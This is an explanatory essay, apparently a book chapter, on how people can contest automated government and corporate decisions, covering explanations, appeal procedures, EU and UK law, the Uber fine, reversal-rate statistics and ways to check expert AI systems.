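Counterfactuals are much better at exposing a factor that the operator had no right to use. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) summarises draft guidance from April 2026 in which the Dutch data protection authority uses a Finnish example. An automated system rejected a man's loan application, and when he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He could object to that without understanding the model.

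Other cases require more knowledge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests in hiring. Even if a better test score would have got him an interview, he still had to show that his illness had lowered his score but didn't affect his work. He could support the second point with reports from earlier jobs, which another applicant might not have.

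Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. Those about the painkiller and the exercise class could both be true of the disability claimant, but only the second helps her show that the agency made a mistake. An operator can therefore choose an explanation that is true but harmless to itself, which Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call explanation hacking. Giving her every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical, because some characteristics may matter only in combination. A model might refuse someone for being neither white nor male, even though changing either fact alone would make no difference. With two such characteristics there are three combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

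### Testing the model and going beyond the file

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own questions, up to a limit, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. The claimant could then ask about her exercise class instead of waiting for the agency to mention it. The limit is necessary because someone who could ask unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote also warn that people who learn how a model works can adjust their answers to suit it, and that already privileged people will find this easiest.

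A case worker costs money, but the questions may be of little use without one. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. But he has thalassemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. To make that argument, he has to know how his diet and his illness affect his iron levels. A claimant with a rare illness may likewise know every relevant fact about herself without knowing which ones matter.

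Freiesleben and colleagues add a test that the agency can run itself. Some of the choices developers make when they train a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers they start with. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose the agency varies these choices to train 100 versions of its model, and 60 refuse the claimant while 40 would pay her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 versions are wrong, so a version chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, assuming that the facts in her file are accurate.

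They count this among the kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. It is a very good reason to review her case but a weaker reason to pay her without looking further, because the 40% describes how unreliable the process of choosing a model is and doesn't show that this refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Even if all 100 versions agree, they may be making the same mistake, for example because the training records misrepresent people with a rare illness. The test also suits small statistical models better than large language models, which would cost far too much to train 100 times.

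The remaining kind of evidence comes from outside the file. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a claimant can produce her hospital letter. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. A refusal that was reasonable given what the system considered may no longer be reasonable once someone considers the letter too. They prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker makes the best possible use of all of it. Officials don't, as the experiments on human review showed, so the agency still has to check whether they handle such letters well. But outside evidence is the only kind that could help the three people in ten who qualify and look exactly like the other seven on file.

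### A convincing account that isn't the real reason

If the agency used a large language model to decide claims, it could ask the model why it refused someone and paste the answer into a letter. In its draft, the Dutch authority rejects this as a form of explanation because such a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. PPC Land reports that the draft uses the square root of 9 as an example. A model that answers "3" and adds that 3 times 3 is 9 has given a good reason to believe the answer, but has not described how it arrived at it.

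A good argument for a refusal is useful even if it didn't cause the refusal, because the claimant can check whether it is sound. It becomes a problem when the agency presents it as the cause.

An account is faithful if it reflects what determined the output. The agency can test this by changing files and running them again. Suppose it takes 500 refusals in which the letter gave the claimant's prescriptions as the reason, removes the prescriptions from each file, and finds that the system still refuses 450 of them. The prescriptions were not necessary for those 450 refusals, though some of the letters may be accurate but incomplete, since a claimant can have two facts against her, either of which would be enough for a refusal. The agency could then remove everything that each letter mentions. If the system still refuses the claim, something that the letter left out was enough for a refusal.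 Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the agency would have to run each file several times.

In an unfaithful letter, the agency tells the claimant with the old exercise class that it refused her claim because of her prescriptions. She spends a month getting her doctor to explain why she takes so little medication. The official accepts the explanation and runs the claim again, and the system refuses it again because of the class. Because the letter is convincing, it hides from her and from any reviewer that the real reason is missing. If the agency had given no reason, she would have known that she was missing one and might have asked for her whole file, and a reviewer would have seen that the agency had not justified its decision.

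A plausible letter may also stop people from appealing. If a third of the wrongly refused claimants who now appeal believed such letters and gave up, officials would correct 300 errors instead of 450. The agency would receive fewer complaints and might conclude that its letters were working well.

One remedy is to hold the agency to the reasons in its letter, so that the refusal is overturned if she rebuts them. The agency then couldn't produce a new reason each time she answers the last one. But this wouldn't reveal whether the system applies a sound reason more harshly to people with one illness than to others, because someone has to compare many cases to find that.

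### Pamuk's objection to individual explanations

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that explanations can increase the state's power over the people they are supposed to help. Someone who learns which change would reverse a decision can use that to get what she wants. But if the explanation gives her only that, she has to take it on trust, and the state gains some power to direct her life, which Pamuk calls "empowering subjection."

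Her example is a tool that predicts whether a child is at risk at home. If officials told parents what to change to keep their child, the list might include stopping drinking, getting treatment or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to try, even if the connection made no sense to them. Each parent who complied would also make the tool's predictions look more accurate, which would make the tool harder to reform.

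The advice about the painkiller has the same fault. A claimant who needs the money might take a drug she doesn't need because the agency's software responds to it. This objection is much stronger against recourse than against contestation. If a counterfactual leads her to the out-of-date information about the exercise class, she can contest the decision without changing anything about her life.

Pamuk has a different worry about transparency, by which she means disclosing how a model works and which factors influenced its outputs. Techniques such as LIME explain a model by building a simplified substitute, and somebody has to decide what to simplify. Most people can't interpret the results, so they depend on experts, who often work for the company that built the system. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an older essay about American government, adds that a right to an individual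 explanation can leave a supplier's trade secrets protected, since the supplier explains one decision to one person and the public learns nothing about what the government bought.

Pamuk instead proposes system-level justification. She lists five things officials could justify: the individual decision, the algorithm's rule, the system's goal, how well its developers trained it for that goal, and its effects on society. Most explanations concern the first two, and she wants officials to concentrate on the other three. They would defend their choices to the public in political terms, and the public could reject the defence. At the benefits agency, officials would have to explain why they accept 1,800 wrong refusals to keep wrong awards down to 1,200, and why people with a rare illness fare much worse than everyone else.

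Pamuk thinks this is what happened with the English exam grades in 2020. The government explained that it had designed the algorithm to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and people could see that this had disadvantaged good students at large state schools. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both resigned. In Pamuk's view the algorithm was legal, so a legal explanation would not have addressed what people were angry about.

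Pamuk contrasts this with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score reports about children at risk. County officials were unusually open about their data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool worsens racial disparities. Pamuk says officials never defended their goals in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

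The students had an advantage over disability claimants because they all received their grades at once and could compare them. The agency refuses 120 people a day, most of whom will never meet, so it would have to publish figures for each illness before claimants could discover what they had in common. Even then, the system-level justification that the public needs would do little for the woman with the wrong entry in her file, who needs to see that entry.

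### The duty to explain in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that a complex description of an algorithm, or of every step it follows, is not by itself a concise and comprehensible explanation, so an agency can't meet its duty just by sending a claimant a formula.

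According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's more detailed draft would require organisations to give everyone a general explanation, usually before any decision. If someone asked about her own case, the organisation would normally have a month to give her the personal data that the system used as factors and explain how much weight each factor had and how they led to the result. The disability claimant would therefore learn about the exercise class. The organisation could shorten its explanation because of trade secrets or a demonstrable risk of cheating, but it could never refuse to explain, and it would have to tell her that it had withheld something and why.

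The authority doubts that current explanation techniques are good enough, and its draft cites a study which found that none yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. Before using an opaque model, an organisation would have to establish whether it could meet its duty to explain. Lawyers writing on Mondaq call this one of the strictest positions so far, and think it may make automated decisions by an opaque language model practically impossible. They point out that an organisation can still explain what data and policies it used, how it validated the model and how to get a human review.

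The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. In July the Mondaq article still referred to a consultation draft, so an agency should treat the details as the regulator's provisional view.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 can cover a refusal that an official made after reading the system's output. As Dziennik.pl (2026) explains, it doesn't entitle her to the source code, but the agency would have to tell her more than that it relied on "a statistical model".

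Dziennik.pl reports that the full requirements for these high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and refers readers to other laws until then. This suggests that Article 86 will apply from the same date. An agency should confirm that in the amending regulation, because the postponed requirements concern the systems themselves and may not cover Article 86, which gives a right to people.

A proposed EU omnibus law may change the data protection rules too. Omnibus laws are meant for technical adjustments and cutting paperwork. Experts consulted by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2026) objected that several of the proposal's changes go further, including those to the safeguards around automated decisions.

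## Setting up and checking an appeal procedure

The claimant who finds the old exercise class in her file has a good objection, but it helps her only if somebody has to consider it and can change the decision. Giving her a right of appeal settles little of this. The agency, or whoever writes its rules, must still decide how she learns of the right, whether anyone can appeal on her behalf, and which parts of the decision she can challenge. It must also decide who hears the appeal, how far that person should trust the software, how long each side has, and what she gets if she wins.

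### Types of procedure

The American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give people a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They classify contestation procedures in two ways. A contestation rule fixes the steps in advance, while a contestation standard asks for something like a fair opportunity to object and leaves the details open. Procedures also differ in whether the law gives people only a procedure or a substantive right as well, against which a reviewer can judge the decision. At the benefits agency, the four combinations might look like this:

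| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | The agency must answer every appeal within 30 days | It must answer within 30 days and pay anyone who cannot walk 50 metres on most days |
| Standard | The agency must give claimants a fair chance to object | It must give them a fair chance to object and must not refuse them unreasonably |

A fixed rule, such as a 30-day deadline for answering appeals, suits a claimant who has no lawyer because she can tell when the agency has broken it. But the agency could meet the deadline by sending her a letter that repeats the refusal. A court could find that this letter breaches a standard of fairness. Until a court does so, the agency decides for itself what is fair.

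A substantive right matters at least as much as an appeal procedure. Disability claimants have such a right because the statute specifies who qualifies. Someone removed from a private platform may have only a procedure, in which a reviewer checks whether the company followed standards it wrote itself.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, look at the software and the organisation around it. They searched research published between 2016 and 2021 for anything that helps people contest automated decisions, and grouped what they found into five features of a system and six practices of the people who build and run it. The features would take roughly this form at the agency:

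| Feature | At the benefits agency |
| --- | --- |
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second system, run by another body, checks each refusal and flags disagreements |
| Interactive control over decisions | Officials can override an output or add facts that the system lacked |
| Explanations of system behaviour | The refusal letter gives the reasons and explains why they justify a refusal |
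| Human review and intervention requests | Claimants can appeal to a person |
| Tools for scrutiny by claimants or third parties | Outsiders can see how the agency built the system and how well it performs |

The six practices in Alfrink and colleagues' framework mostly aim to prevent bad decisions. Developers should assess likely harms before they start, let the people affected argue about the data and the model while both can still change, and test the system before release. After release, the operator should monitor results, train the people who use the system, and give outside bodies a supervising role. Alfrink and colleagues call the framework preliminary. They compiled it from other researchers' recommendations and don't show that people fare better under a system that follows all of them, so it is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a test to pass.

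### Notice

Many people don't know they can object. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions about them, almost eight years after that right took effect.

Landau and colleagues recommend announcing the system in advance. This lets claimants' organisations object to the design, but few individuals will read an announcement about a benefit they have not yet claimed. Notice sent with a refusal reaches the people affected, but only after the decision has been made.

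The agency could also write to people it is about to refuse, list the facts it is relying on and give them two weeks to correct any errors. The woman with the exercise class would probably spot the mistake and never need to appeal. The letters would delay 30,000 decisions a year by two weeks. Sending them to everyone would delay the 70,000 awards too, with less to gain.

A refusal letter should state what part the software played, how to appeal, by when, and where to get free help. Alfrink and colleagues recommend combining the explanation of how the agency decides with the appeal process itself, so that people learn what kind of argument would help as they write theirs. The agency can test its letters by phoning 200 refused claimants a few weeks later and asking whether they can appeal. If 70 don't know, the agency has found a fault it could not have found in its records, which list only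 the letters it sent.

### Who may contest, and what they may contest

If only the claimant can appeal, she keeps control of her case and her medical file. But she also carries the whole burden of appealing, which Alfrink and colleagues identify as a risk of appeal procedures. They suggest letting third parties represent people and letting them talk to the decision-maker directly instead of exchanging letters.

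They also want groups to be able to act together, because people can suffer harm as members of a group. By bringing one appeal for many people with the rare illness that the system handles badly, a patients' organisation could compare their files and find a pattern that none of them could see alone. But the organisation may want a ruling that helps future claimants, while a member may prefer a quick settlement that covers this month's rent, so a group appeal should not stop members from bringing their own.

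Alfrink and colleagues point out that publishing the outcomes of appeals would help people find others in the same position. If an illness is very rare, even an anonymous summary might identify the person who appealed, so the agency should ask her before publishing it.

A claimant might object to the data, the rule, the output or the use of the system at all. These objections need different reviewers and different remedies:

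| What she contests | Her argument | Who could settle it | What should follow if she is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The data | "I gave up that class eight months ago" | A caseworker | The agency corrects the record and decides again |
| The rule | "You counted my best day, and the law says most days" | A tribunal or court | The agency decides again for everyone it refused under that rule |
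| The output | "Your facts are right, but I still can't walk 50 metres" | A reviewer who can take new evidence | The agency pays her, with arrears |
| The use of the system | "It keeps getting my illness wrong" | A court or regulator | The agency stops using it for those claims |

Operators have a reason to restrict the grounds of appeal to data errors. A caseworker can correct a date in minutes but can't decide whether Parliament authorised the software, and the agency doesn't want to argue that question 3,000 times a year. But this restriction would leave claimants unable to challenge software that misstates the law. The agency can avoid both problems by accepting every objection on one form and sending each to the body that can deal with it. Claimants then don't have to work out what kind of mistake the agency made before they complain.

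### The reviewer

An internal review by an official in the same agency is cheap and can be quick, but the official may not want to embarrass her colleagues. A tribunal is more independent, but slower and more expensive. Many appeal procedures use both and require people to try the internal review first.

That requirement leads some people with good cases to give up. In the example, the agency's reviewers uphold 2,487 of the 3,000 contested refusals, and 450 of those are wrong. If one in five of the losing claimants goes on to a tribunal, and people with good cases are no more persistent than the rest, the tribunal will hear about 90 of the 450 and the other 360 claimants will give up. Sending every appeal straight to the tribunal would prevent this, but the tribunal would then hear 3,000 cases a year instead of about 500. The agency could also forward every rejected appeal to the tribunal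 automatically unless the claimant asks it not to, which would keep the internal stage without making claimants start again.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts an internal unit as a private company's first reviewer if the unit is structurally separate and people can then appeal to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Whoever the reviewer is, he says, the operator must not be able to choose which cases it hears and must hand over the records needed to re-examine the decision properly, including material about the model when the decision depends on it. He adds that the reviewer should have to respond to every substantial point.

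Alfrink and colleagues add that a reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and more information than the system gave her. A reviewer who sees only the output and the file it was based on can do little except agree or guess.

The reviewer could be another piece of software. Sparks and Jayaram would accept that for government decisions, and the second system in Alfrink and colleagues' framework could check all 30,000 refusals cheaply. But it would be a poor final judge, because if its developer trained it on the same records as the first system, it may repeat that system's mistakes and appear to confirm them. A person is also easier to hold to account. A claimant can hold an official to the reasons she gives, and a superior or a court can discipline her if she ignores the evidence. This is a better reason to keep a person at the end than the one Alfrink and colleagues draw on from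 others' work, which is that contesting a decision requires an exchange of arguments, and a machine can explain how it decided but not why the decision was right. Language models can now argue about both.

### How much weight the system's output gets

The system is right in 97% of all cases, but in only 70% of the refusals that reach a reviewer. An agency that trains its reviewers with the 97% figure is therefore teaching them to defer to the system too much.

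The weight a reviewer should give the system's output also depends on the objection. If the file contained a false fact, the reviewer cannot rely on the output until someone reruns the system with the correct one. If the objection is about what the law means, the output deserves no weight. It deserves the most weight when everyone accepts the facts and the rule, and the system has a good record with claims of that kind.

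Reviewers could decide each contested claim without seeing the system's output. If they were wrong in 8% of these cases, their usual error rate, they would correct 828 of the 900 wrong refusals and overturn 168 of the 2,100 correct ones. That would remove 660 errors overall, compared with 387 under the present arrangement. They would probably do worse, because contested claims are harder than average and whatever misled the system may mislead them too.

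The agency could test whether reviewers should see the system's output by randomly sending 500 appeals to reviewers who see it and 500 to reviewers who don't, then asking a panel of doctors to check both sets of decisions. It could also try a compromise in which the reviewer writes down a provisional decision, looks at the output, and explains why she has or hasn't changed her mind. The written reasons would help the tribunal if the case went further.

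### Deadlines and remedies

A short deadline for appealing, such as 30 days, means that memories and medical evidence are fresh. It also shuts out people who were in hospital when the decision letter came, so the deadline needs an exception for people with a good reason for appealing late.

Abiri wants operators to publish short timelines for answering appeals, and says silence should not count as a refusal. Late appeals could instead succeed automatically. This would put the most pressure on the agency, but if it failed to answer 500 appeals with the same mix of claims as the rest, it would pay 350 people who don't qualify along with 150 who do. Sending late cases to the tribunal would avoid those wrong payments, but claimants would have to keep waiting. The agency could also pay claimants provisionally until it decides, which would protect people who need the money for rent. However, letting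 claimants keep the payments if they lose would encourage weak appeals, while making them repay the money would deter poor claimants.

A claimant who wins her appeal should usually get the benefit she was owed, including payments for the months she missed. Lyons and colleagues, whose work Alfrink and colleagues draw on, would also allow compensation for the harm the wrong decision caused. If she borrowed at high interest to pay her rent, back payments alone would leave her worse off than a correct decision would have.

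Her case may also expose a fault that affects others. Once a tribunal finds that the software counted people's best days, the agency should look for everyone it refused for that reason. It can do so only if it recorded the model version, input data and decision rules used for each claim. An agency that overwrites the old model with every update may be unable to find them. Alfrink and colleagues think that just keeping such a log could be a huge improvement. Abiri would go further and let people petition for a change to the rules, with periodic reviews of recurring problems.

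### Rights to contest in current law

The European right that Huq questions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) lists contract, consent and authorisation by law as the three exceptions. Under the first two, the operator must let the person contest the decision with a human.

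A benefits agency would normally rely on the third, in which case Article 22 leaves the safeguards to the law that authorises the automated decisions. A claimant's right to a human reviewer may therefore depend on the benefits statute. A good statute would deal with each of the steps above. Disability claims also involve health data, for which Article 22 sets stricter conditions.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for operators to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve each output. The case concerned a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. A company that supplies scores to a benefits agency could be in the same position, even if an official signs the letter. PPC Land reports that the Dutch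 authority's draft guidance from March 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when the case calls for it.

The EU's proposed omnibus law may weaken these protections. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an operator can automate a decision even when a human could have made it.

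The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Mills & Reeve explain that under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can make automated decisions based on its own legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. It must still tell people about these decisions and give them a way to contest them, including human review. The Act keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use health data, so an agency deciding disability claims has less of this freedom than a shop or bank.

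California's rules on automated decision-making apply to private businesses that use the technology for significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing and work. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must give notice before using it and generally let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to apply from the same date.

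An appeal would serve most people in the invented example better than an opt-out, because they would keep the system's more accurate first decision and get a second look, instead of having less accurate officials decide their claims. People with the rare illness would do better to opt out, since officials decide their claims more accurately than the system does, but they would need to be told this.

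Neither Article 22 nor the British provisions specify how much weight a reviewer should give the output, so an agency that meets its legal duties will still have to decide that itself.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for making fully automated decisions about its drivers. Paganini (2026) quotes the authority's statement in *When the Algorithm Fires You*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it detected possible fraud or their ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The authority found "no human assessment here", and said Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the authority, Uber has since stopped the violations.

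Reuters reviewed the decision, dated 17 August. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of suspected fraud in which drivers seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or to have accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. A driver might have an innocent explanation for either, such as a closed road, and a person could have asked him for it before he lost any income.

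Uber disputes some of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That number covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers lost income through temporary suspensions.

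Uber also says that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension. Paganini notes that the appeal will have to establish whether these protections existed at the time. Even if they did, they may not be a complete defence. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. Mills & Reeve conclude only that a human must be available to step in when people think the result is unfair. Which of these is required depends on the exceptions in Article 22. If one applies, a company can decide automatically and offer human review afterwards. Otherwise, the automated decision is unlawful, however good the appeal procedure is.

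The drivers got this far by acting together. PPC Land reports that 171 of them in France went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to CNIL, the French regulator. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020. The case then went to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters are there. A single suspended driver would have struggled to pursue a multinational company through two regulators for six years.

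Drivers who lost work have not received compensation through the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action to seek compensation. The fine may also be reduced or overturned. Mills & Reeve wrote on 4 November that Uber had appealed, and PPC Land adds that Uber is still fighting the Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024. An analysis it cites found that companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. Until a court rules, only the regulator has found that Uber broke the law.

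### How often people appeal and win

The most data on appeals against refusals comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, often require approval before a patient can have a treatment. The health research organisation KFF found that in 2023 the insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed their decision in 81.7% of these appeals.

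That is about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 reversals. People probably appealed when they had the strongest cases, so the four-fifths reversal rate can't be applied to the 2.8 million refusals that nobody contested. Some of the reversed refusals may also have been reasonable, with the insurer changing its decision because the doctor sent in a document that was missing the first time. The figures cover refusals by people as well as software, so they don't measure the accuracy of automated decisions. They do show that appeals can be very rare even when a large majority of them succeed.

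The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to an online platform when it removes a post or restricts an account, and then take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission has reported that users have contested about 165 million such decisions with the platforms since 2024, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

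The independent bodies may be fairer to users, or they may receive better cases from users, because people who pursue a dispute beyond the platform are likely to feel strongly that they are right. To compare these bodies with the platform's own reviewers, somebody would have to give both the same cases.

### Reading a reversal rate

The reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that a reviewer changes. The benefits agency's reviewers change 513 of 3,000 contested refusals, or 17%. A newspaper might apply that percentage to all 30,000 refusals and report that 5,100 disabled people had wrongly lost their benefits, when the real figure is 1,800. The agency might announce that reviewers changed only 0.5% of its 100,000 decisions. That is true, but treating that figure as the error rate counts every uncontested error as a correct decision.

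Nor does the 17% show how well the reviewers are doing. Each row in this table produces the same reversal rate:

| Wrong refusals among the 3,000 | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals upheld | Correct refusals overturned | Total changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 450 | 450 | 63 | 513 |
| 513 | 513 | 0 | 0 | 513 |
| 1,710 | 513 | 1,197 | 0 | 513 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 483 | 513 |

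The first row is the running example. The reviewers make no mistakes in the second row and miss most of the errors in the third. In the last row, almost every change replaces a correct refusal with a wrong award. An outsider who sees only the reversal rate can't tell these agencies apart.

The reversal rate (*r*) depends on the share of contested decisions that are wrong (*q*), the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch (*c*), and the share of correct decisions that they overturn (*w*). Here *c* and *w* have the same meaning as in the break-even calculation for human review. The formula is *r* = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*w*. For the agency, that is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.03, or 17.1%.

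The agency can estimate *c* and *w* by mixing test cases into its reviewers' work. These would be old claims for which a panel of doctors has already established the right answer, disguised so that reviewers can't recognise them. If the reviewers correct 50 of 100 wrong refusals and overturn 3 of 100 correct ones, the agency can rearrange the formula to find the share of real contested refusals that are wrong:

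*q* = (*r* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*) = (0.171 − 0.03) / (0.50 − 0.03) = 0.30

This is only an estimate. Reviewers whose true detection rate is 40% or 60% could easily catch 50 of 100 test cases, and those rates would put *q* at about 38% or 25%, even if the 3% were exact. The method also fails if the test cases are easier than real appeals. The panel can check the estimate directly by re-examining a random sample of refusals that reviewers upheld. In the example, it should find that about 36 in every 200 were wrong.

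Changes in the reversal rate are just as easy to misread. If the agency made its appeal form so difficult that only 600 people finished it, 360 of whom had been wrongly refused, the same reviewers would reverse about 187 refusals. The reversal rate would rise to 31%, which might look like a more generous system, but the number of wrong refusals corrected would fall from 450 to 180. If free advice instead brought in 9,000 appeals, 1,350 of them against wrong refusals, the reversal rate would drop to 10% while the reviewers corrected 675 errors. They would also make about 230 wrong awards instead of 63, so the agency should track both corrected errors and wrong awards.

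Claimants' opinions of an appeal procedure are also an uncertain guide to whether it corrects mistakes. Abiri treats legitimacy as a matter of what people believe, and expects them to accept decisions more readily if they can get an impartial second look. But he also cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that legal form alone made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate. An agency could therefore win acceptance with an appeal procedure that seldom corrects anything. Abiri himself warns that organisations can earn deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice.

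He proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules that follow. For each illness, the agency should record how many people it refused, how many appealed and how many won. It should also record why each refusal was reversed, to distinguish reversals based on a new hospital letter from those based on a false entry in the file. If 60 of the 513 reversals involved exercise classes that people had given up, the agency would know that its attendance records were out of date, and readers of next year's register could see whether it had corrected them.

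## Judging a dispute without matching the system's expertise

The benefits agency can test its reviewers on old claims only if a panel of doctors already knows the right answers. If the system judges disability better than any doctor, a tribunal that trusts the panel over the system will mostly turn good decisions into bad ones. The tribunal needs ways to find errors without relying on someone more expert than the system.

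### How courts choose between experts

Courts face a milder form of this problem whenever experts disagree. In an English or American trial over a collapsed bridge, each side can call an engineer, whom the other side's lawyer can question. A judge or jury that could not have designed the bridge then decides whom to believe. Learned Hand, who later became one of America's best-known judges, complained in 1901 that this asks too much of jurors, who need experts because they can't judge the subject themselves.

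In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal trial judges to screen expert evidence before admitting it, considering whether the expert's theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique produces errors, and whether the field generally accepts it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that a novice choosing between two experts can also consider how well each answers the other, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. He added that agreement among experts means little unless they reached their views independently, because followers who only repeat a leader add no evidence.

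Most of these checks work because experts have rivals who can tell when they are bluffing. When software outperforms every doctor, a doctor testifying for the claimant may miss its mistakes and object to correct decisions. If the tribunal asked instead whether doctors generally accept the software's conclusions, any finding that doctors don't yet know about would count against the software.

The tribunal can still look at results. It can also have the software decide the same case again with one detail changed, which is hard to do with an engineer. For some questions, it can ask for a proof that a simple program can check. Failing that, it can listen to two AI advocates argue.

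### Comparing predictions with outcomes

*Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter about algorithms in the professions, contrasts predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within thirty days with predicting whether he has pneumonia. Anyone can check the first prediction against the hospital's admission log, but checking the second requires medical training. A tribunal of laypeople can therefore check predictions about readmission unaided. Similarly, in Flint, anyone who looked into the hole could see what a pipe was made of, however the city had chosen it.

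The operator has to record its prediction before the outcome is known, in words specific enough to check. "There is a 70% chance that she will be able to walk 50 metres on 1 March" is specific enough, but "Her condition should improve" is too vague. One wrong forecast proves little, because a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. The tribunal therefore needs many 70% forecasts, which are called calibrated if about 70% of them come true.

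Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose half of 100 claimants recover within six months. One forecaster gives everybody a 50% chance. Another gives 50 people an 80% chance, of whom 40 recover, and gives the rest a 20% chance, of whom 10 recover. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps the agency tell who is likely to recover. A clerk who knows no medicine can compare them using the Brier score, which is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.16.

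Checking decisions against their outcomes suits decisions that an agency makes often and whose results appear soon, unless the decision itself hides the result, as refusals often do. If the agency followed up only the people it pays, it would find 1,200 errors in 70,000 awards, or 1.7%, and never discover that 6% of its refusals are wrong. Paying a random sample of refused claimants would show how often refusals are wrong. Old records are a cheaper but weaker substitute. Before the system arrived, lenient officials paid people whom strict ones would have refused, so the agency may already know how some of those people fared.

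Other outcomes come too late. If an illness takes five years to run its course, the developer will have replaced the software long before anyone can judge how well it worked. Raz might accept a good record in place of an explanation, but a claimant who needs rent this month can't wait for the software to build one.

### Checking a proof that is hard to find

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It might take you a while to work out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,051, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, you can confirm it with a pencil. A machine-checked proof extends this to questions that no human has been able to answer:

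1. Someone writes the claim in a formal language such as Lean.
2. A person or a model writes the proof as a series of small steps.
3. A checking program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, and rejects the proof if one doesn't.
4. Someone who knows the subject confirms that the formal claim means what people take it to mean.

A model can't get a false step past the Lean proof checker, however much better it is at mathematics than its readers. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), which discusses ten results that OpenAI published in August, points out that people still have to do the last part of the checking.

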